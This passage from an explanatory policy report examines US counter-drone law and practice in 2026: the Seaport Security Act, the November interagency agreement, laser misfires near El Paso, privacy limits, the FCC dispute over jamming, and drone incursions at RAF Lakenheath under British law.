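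The protected airspace would almost certainly reach 1,000 feet under the bill, although Harvey and DiBella give 400 feet, as does WorkBoat. PortNews compared Harvey and DiBella's statement with the filed bill and found that the bill sets the limit at 1,000 feet and lets the FAA raise it. PRIA's *Seaport Security Act of 2026*, a summary of the bill's provisions, also gives 1,000 feet. The 400-foot figure comes from statements promoting the bill.

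The *Seaport Security Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) has made little progress. Representative Jimmy Patronis introduced it on June 9, and it went to two House committees. PRIA lists three cosponsors, all Republicans, and no votes. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. A companion proposal, the *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would give counter-drone powers to private owners of critical infrastructure.

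The main benefit of H.R. 9229 would be a faster response, since only someone already at the port could act in time if drones took off from a container there. But PRIA's summary mentions no training requirement, and dozens of port security teams with jammers could cause accidents. Congress could require these teams to take the same courses and use the same approved equipment that it requires of police.

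Some ports may not need to wait for the bill. Los Angeles, for example, has its own port police, who could seek certification and a standing plan under the existing law. Such ports may need places at the FBI school more than they need a new law.

### What Washington did in late 2026

On November 9, 2026, the Pentagon and the Departments of Homeland Security, Transportation, Energy and Justice announced a shared process for evaluating counter-drone equipment and deciding how to use it safely. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) notes that the announcement did not identify a new or imminent threat. Newsroom America's *DHS and Four Federal Departments Expand Interagency Effort to Counter Drone Threats* (2026) describes the agreement as a memorandum of understanding. Such a memorandum can set out how the departments consult one another, but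 it can't give them powers that Congress hasn't granted.

Coordination was a problem. In June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that eight of his department's 22 components ran their own counter-drone programmes, according to IANS's *US seeks new powers to stop drone threats* (2026). He asked for broader legal powers and said that more people wanted to attend the FBI school than it could take.

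He also reported that counter-drone teams were protecting all 11 American World Cup stadiums and had brought down more than 60 drones there. This is good evidence that the system can handle hobbyists at an event planned for in advance. But Mullin said that more sophisticated drones were harder to stop and that some could be brought down only by physical force. In November his department tested several counter-drone technologies, with a focus on physical interception (Brest, 2026, *DHS tests counter-drone weapons on reservation with focus on kinetic options*).

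The armed forces are also trying to learn more from the data they collect. *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026) reported on December 4 that Air Force officials hoped to spread an analysis tool across the military. Better analysis may reveal patterns in repeated flights like those at Langley, but it would help less against drones that attack on their first flight.

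The House Homeland Security Committee's *Emerging Drone Threats and the Security of America's Critical Infrastructure* announces a subcommittee hearing for December 10, 2026. The listed witnesses represent the drone industry, oil refiners and gas pipelines. None represents a port, although the subcommittee is responsible for maritime security.

### Balloons, phones and falling debris

Two mistakes in Texas explain much of the concern about air safety. Poss told Autonomy Global that a laser the Army had lent to Homeland Security shot down a party balloon near El Paso, and that the FAA restricted flights in response. In February 2026 the military used a laser on a drone that turned out to belong to CBP. The FAA then closed more airspace around Fort Hancock (Funk and Toropin, 2026, *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say*).

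Supporters of the lasers can cite the safety assessment the government has since completed and the three drug-cartel drones the military shot down in August, as Stone (2026) reported in *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*. But a laser that is safe for airliners can still hit the wrong drone. The agencies need a reliable way to tell one another what they are flying, and the November agreement may help.

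Falling debris is a particular worry at a cruise terminal, where a disabled drone could land on passengers. By law, the armed forces must consider the risk of injury and property damage, and people who suffer losses can file claims. Police must judge that a threat is credible and keep their response proportionate. These rules are sensible, but they depend on knowing what the drone is. Debris is usually the lesser danger when a drone is carrying explosives into a crowd, but shooting down a tourist's camera drone may be more dangerous than letting it fly.

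A large attack would make this judgement easier, since a hundred unannounced drones heading for a naval base are very unlikely to belong to hobbyists. Commanders could decide in advance to open fire sooner on large groups than on single drones.

Agencies may intercept a drone's signals without the operator's consent, which gives privacy advocates reason to worry. The armed forces generally can't keep records of those signals for more than 180 days, and they must publish annual reports on privacy violations and drones they destroyed improperly. Police may not use their powers "solely" to interfere with protests and other protected activity. That word leaves a gap, because an officer who wants to stop a journalist's drone can usually cite a safety reason as well.

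Mobile-phone companies object to letting police jam drones. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that certified officers would not be liable under section 333, which bans jamming, according to its *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*. The industry's trade association, CTIA, replied that only Congress can lift the ban and had chosen not to. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) reports that CTIA also wants a monitored trial first and a way to make police stop jamming if phones lose service. A stop procedure would cost little and seems worth having. The FCC's nationwide permission for police to use the necessary frequencies lasts only 180 days and will expire around the end of December 2026 unless the agency renews it.

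### Lakenheath and British law

American forces have the same trouble abroad. In November 2026 they responded to unauthorised drones over RAF Lakenheath, an air base in eastern England that the US Air Force uses (Stassis, 2026, *US forces respond to unauthorized drone activity at RAF Lakenheath*). The American statute covers only sites in the United States, so American forces there depend on British law and agreements with the British government.

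Britain has relied mainly on its police. A 2021 law lets officers order a pilot to land a drone, and a senior officer can authorise interference with its radio signals. These powers apply throughout the country, without an American-style list of protected sites. They work best when police can find the pilot or have time to seek permission, but police probably couldn't do either if the drones were launched nearby.

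In early 2026 the British government proposed letting defence personnel stop drones that threaten bases, without waiting for the police. Congress gave the American armed forces that power in 2016, seven years before the drone flights over Langley.
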